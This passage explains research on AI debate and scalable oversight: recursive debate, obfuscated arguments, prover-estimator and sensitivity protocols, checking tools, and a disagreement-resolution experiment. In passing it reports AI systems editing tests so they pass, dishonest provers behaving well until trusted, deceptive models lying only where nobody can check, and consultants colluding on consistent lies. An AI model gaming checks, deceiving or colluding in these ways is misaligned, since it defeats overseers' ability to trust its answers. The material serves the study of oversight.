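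Whether a jury will help therefore depends on how well jurors judge the questions and arguments that debaters choose to show them. Their average reliability on ordinary questions is weak evidence of this, and Irving has the same problem with ε.

People chosen for their different backgrounds might have fewer biases in common. Some evidence for this comes from AI judges, although three-person votes were also fairly accurate in the human debates run by Carro and colleagues. When juries of seven, drawn from five different models and given varied personas, discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Discussion did not help juries made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy went from 51% to 48%. Using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference for either kind of jury. *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI's research agenda on human supervision, lists as an open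 question whether pooling human judgements would improve the training of AI systems.

However, a diverse jury can't make up for missing evidence. Every juror in the bridge debate reads the same sentence about the ten-tonne lorry, and none of them can see the sentence after it. Unless the opponent quotes that sentence, the jurors may all make the same mistake, even if they are otherwise very different.

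## How much must be checked, and by what means?

In the debate about the ten-tonne lorry, the judge needed only one more sentence of the inspector's report, but didn't know which sentence to ask for. In recursive debate, the debaters have to find what the judge should check. They keep narrowing their dispute until one small claim remains, and the judge checks only that claim.

### Halving a dispute

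Suppose a council has paid eight invoices for bridge repairs, of 14, 9, 22, 5, 17, 8, 11 and 6 thousand pounds. The total is 92. Alice says it is 95, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to open one invoice.

Alice must first divide her total between the first four invoices and the last four. She says 50 and 45. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these subtotals must be wrong too, and Bob disputes the 45. Alice divides it into 25 for the fifth and sixth invoices and 20 for the seventh and eighth. Bob disputes the 20, which she divides into 11 and 9. He then disputes the 9. The judge opens the eighth invoice, reads 6, and rules against Alice.

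That took three divisions. A million invoices would take 20, and the judge would still open only one. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true figures at each division, and the last invoice would have matched her figure whichever part Bob chose to dispute. But if the judge could not open any invoice, he would have only Alice's word against Bob's, and the debate would be cheap talk again.

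In 2018, Irving and colleagues used recursion to prove a theorem about what debate can settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues sketch a proof in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that repeatedly halves a computation. One debater, Alice, claims that a computer will answer yes after an enormous number of steps. She states what its memory contains at the halfway point, and the other debater, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until only two neighbouring steps remain, which the judge can compare directly. A hundred rounds are enough for a computation of 2^100 steps, a 31-digit number.

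A judge with a modest amount of time can settle any question that a computer with a modest amount of memory could answer, however long the computer would take. "Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Complexity theorists call this class of problems PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters can do the whole computation themselves, so that Bob always knows which half is wrong.

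Real disputes can narrow in the same way, though not by equal halves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to software. A second system reviews the change and says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the software.

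### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, a serious obstacle they had seen in debates between people. In such an argument, both debaters may know that one of many plausible steps is wrong, but neither can tell which.

The standard example is a very large number *x* that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime without revealing a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. Bob picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, the chance that Bob is still following the false statement is one in a million. When a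 single number is left, the judge tests it and almost certainly finds that it does not divide *x*, so Alice wins.

Verifiable evidence exists here, since the judge can check any individual number with one division, but Bob can't say which number to test. Lipman and Seppi's rule, "believe unless refuted", works only if an opponent who knows the truth can produce the disproof, and Bob knows the truth but can't. The judge also can't simply distrust arguments of this kind, because if *x* were prime, Alice would make exactly the same argument and every step would be true.

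*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, was an earlier attempt to deal with debaters that have limited computing power. Its protocols let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar who can do exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument instead of expanding only the disputed part. In the software example, the first system would have to document every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

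### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. He no longer has to find the faulty subclaim, but he does have to express the right amount of doubt about each one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and the judge checks the last subclaim they reach.

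Alice gains points and Bob loses them when she correctly predicts the direction of his error. In the last round, the judge's answer reveals the error. In earlier rounds, it appears as a mismatch between the probability Bob gave a claim and the probabilities he gives its parts.

In the example of the prime number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the statement is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her expected gain is

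0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

To do better, Alice would have to know where the flaw is. An obfuscated argument therefore doesn't help her, because it depends on neither debater knowing that.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. First, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument meets a condition called stability, can secure a minimum reward whatever the estimator does. Second, even without stability, some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. If she is right 70% of the time, she gets about 70% of what an honest prover could secure.

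The estimator may need much more computation than the prover. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so the prover can make only a few per round. The estimator must also have access to the same knowledge as the prover. A much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator had no defence against, Irving told a reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an informal account of the protocol.

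The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists for any given prover, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so developers would have to find the estimator by training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, using QuALITY stories and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the story.

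Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not simply a lack of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their result shows that these models couldn't play the game, but not whether stronger ones could learn to.

### Stability and shared mistakes

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can cause only a small error about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument with a smaller ρ is more stable.

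A proof in which all 100 steps must hold is unstable. Suppose the proof is correct and Bob wants to deny it. He says that one step is wrong and could equally be any of the 100, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. He is wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, and an honest Alice can win very little from him. The protocol cannot distinguish her argument from a liar's obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but it makes some true answers impossible to defend.

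(The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found it and corrected it.)

Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the theory but said it does not solve her original examples. In her view, the hard part was always telling honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones, and anyone can reject them all to avoid being fooled. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

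Independent evidence makes an argument stable, just as independent jurors make a majority verdict reliable. Suppose 11 records support an answer, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if all 11 copied one newspaper report that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time.

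*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a note posted online, uses a shared blind spot of this kind to show how a prover could mislead the judge. Each record is as reliable as before, so checking records one at a time would not reveal the problem. Even if the errors have a correlation of only 0.01, no number of records carries more information than 100 independent ones, at least by the usual measure based on variance. An auditor could estimate the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, but a dishonest prover might behave well until the auditor trusted it.

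Brown-Cohen and Irving had raised the same difficulty themselves, asking whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent of one another. An opponent might help by tracing all 11 records to the newspaper, but only if the sources are available.

### Counting the checks

The two main 2026 results on how much a judge must check give very different numbers, because they make different assumptions about the opponent.

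Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to read. They use a method called cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob gives the location of one mistake. The judge reads the location, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of *m* steps, this takes

log₂(*m*) + 3 bits,

or about 23 for a million steps. Twenty of those bits only tell the judge where to look. The researchers also proved that for any question in the 2018 theorem's class, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length, and that if the answer depends on every part of the question, it can't grow more slowly.

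This is encouraging, but the number of bits checked doesn't measure how much work the judge does. Checking one step of a calculation takes a moment, while one step of a legal argument could take an afternoon. The debaters in this model also have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its protocol, Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how the conclusion uses each one, and they repeat the process on it. A person checks the last claim. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaim is false.

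Li and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most published papers on a topic support some conclusion. If there are 99 papers, at least 50 must support the conclusion for the claim to be true.

| What Alice says | Papers she must have wrong if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds such a paper |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | at least 17 | at least 26% |
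| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | at least 1 | at least 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all must | at least 1 | at least 1% |

In the first case Bob checks one of the 66 papers. In the other two he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if she is right.

In the first case, ρ is about 4 because a check catches a lie about one time in four. If each paper's reliability depends on further evidence of the same kind, the chances multiply, so after *d* levels a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With five levels and ρ = 4, that minimum is one in 1,024, and catching a lie 95% of the time could take about 3,100 runs with one human check each. This is far less work than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a five-level tree with 99 branches at each point, but far more than reading the 23 bits a judge needs when Bob can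 find the mistake himself.

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only answer questions, so they call their protocol instance-optimal. It also improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and because each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

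Whether 3,100 checks are too many depends on what they are for. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes training methods that make honesty a model's best policy from mechanisms that catch a model saying something false while it is in use. In training, developers can spread checks over many questions because an occasional penalty may be enough to discourage lying, although rare penalties slow learning. But when the model is in use, someone relying on a particular answer needs to know whether that answer is true.

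Random checks can work even without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They developed protocols in which a single model proves its answer to a judge, provided that the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If a false answer needs at least 1% of the judgements behind it to be wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one wrong judgement about 95% of the time. The protocols must also establish that the model asked the human judge the right questions.

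This protocol, like that of Li and colleagues, fails for arguments that depend on every step being correct. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model protocol can handle every question when human judgement is a black box. An opponent who can locate the error is most useful for the arguments that random checks can't handle.

### What each check can settle

In the theory, the final check is a single correct answer from the judge. In practice, a tool can often supply that answer, but each tool works only for a narrow kind of question.

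| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a quotation | Whether the words are in the source | Whether they are true and fairly chosen |
| Running a program | What it does with a given input | What it does with other inputs |
| Checking a formal proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
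| Retrieving a source | Whether the work exists and what it contains | Whether the work is right |
| Examining experimental data | What the experimenters recorded | How they collected it and what they left out |

Running a program is especially useful when the judge can't be trusted to work through it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), which reports experiments on code and logic, describes a program that gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic correctly pointed this out. The judge then wrote a table of checks, wrongly stating in it that the program had a special rule for zero, and rejected the criticism with high confidence. Running the program once on zero would have shown that the critic was right.

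In another of their cases, a program had to decide whether a tree-shaped network with *n* points could have a given total *s* for the sizes of its branches. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge at first accepted the program after trying the examples supplied with the problem. The critic then explained the correct minimum, and the judge tried three points with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. A computer could have run either set of tests, but someone had to think of the one that exposed the error. The opponent therefore chooses the check, and the tool makes sure that neither debater can lie about the result.

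That works only if the debaters cannot tamper with the tool. Li and colleagues note that AI systems trained on programming tasks often cheat when they can, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. If a debater could have rewritten a test, the judge has no verified evidence from the fact that it passed.

Formal proof deals with the fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate handles worst. Lean checks every step of a proof by computer, so a chain of 100 steps is no longer fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the less exact ones. A formal proof also avoids a problem that Elasky and colleagues met in pilot debates on mathematics. Models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems released in the previous few months. Refuting a step in such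 a solution gives little evidence about whether the answer is right.

The other checks need more interpretation. In the software dispute, retrieving the documentation would have supported the wrong side, because it described a different version of the library from the one installed. The useful check was on the software itself. Experimental data can be reported selectively. Li and colleagues describe a researcher who calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then reports only the most surprising one. The data and the calculation can both be genuine, so a judge needs a record of the unreported analyses to find the problem.

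### Knowledge without a source and questions of value

Some true answers come with no evidence that a tool can check. Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate from text that comes without translations. The model might translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument for its translation that a person could follow. A debater who invents a meaning can sound as sure as one who gives the right meaning. The judge might look at how often the model has been right about sentences with known meanings, but that record doesn't show whether it is right about this sentence, and a deceptive model could lie only about sentences nobody can check.

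Jacob Pfau, also replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, proposed testing debate on questions of expert taste by asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater may offer a different valid proof, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater has to argue that one approach is more natural than another, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Experimenters can look up the answer in the textbook, so this is a good test of how debaters manage when the judge can't check it.

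On questions of value, even the experimenter has no answer to look up. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a council should close its bridge. They might narrow the debate to two points: the chance that a hanger will fail this year, and whether that risk is worth accepting to spare drivers a long detour. An engineer can inspect the hangers, but the second point depends on the judge's opinion.

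The mathematical models treat that opinion as the truth. Recursion can break a large question of value into smaller ones, but it can't correct a judge who gets the smaller ones wrong. In another reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner imagined people who always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to produce inconsistent answers. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and can defeat the method before the rules of debate even apply.

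Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless answers and errors caused by the question's wording but, as with juries, it would not help if the people shared a prejudice.

### Resolving the disagreement first

Another approach is to ask the models to settle their dispute before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed this idea from human mediation. Two models, called consultants, first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step the disagreement depends on. Each then states how confident it is and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues for up to five turns. A weaker judge then reads the whole exchange and answers the question.

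The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly academic, on which exactly one of the two consultants was initially right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The judges' accuracy, averaged over both models and three sets of questions, was 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with standard debate. Results differed greatly between the two pairs of consultants.

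| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Exactly one consultant was right, so a coin toss between their two answers would score 50%. Debate did no better than that on average. A stricter baseline is a judge who always trusts the stronger consultant. That judge would have scored 64.6% overall, slightly more than with disagreement resolution, but would have to know which consultant was stronger. Only the second pair scored higher by talking than its stronger member did alone.

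In the first pair, GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, and in 36% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both consultants settle on the wrong answer. A judge who sees two experts agree has little reason to suspect that both are wrong. When the consultants agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended almost entirely on the consultants. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

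Jiang and colleagues assume that both consultants are trying to find the truth, and say that their method is as vulnerable as debate to a model that isn't. It may be more vulnerable in one respect, because a dishonest consultant can refuse to change its position until the other gives in, leaving nobody to object. In 2018, Irving and colleagues rejected a reward for joint honesty because the debaters could collude on consistent lies, and training two models to agree could create a similar incentive. Jiang and colleagues did not train their consultants, so their experiment does not test whether such training would lead to collusion.

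The search for a crux could still be useful if the judge had a tool to check it. For example, the judge could settle a disagreement about which version of a library is installed by checking the version, without a vote or compromise. But Jiang and colleagues' judges had only the transcript, and the consultants had already agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases.
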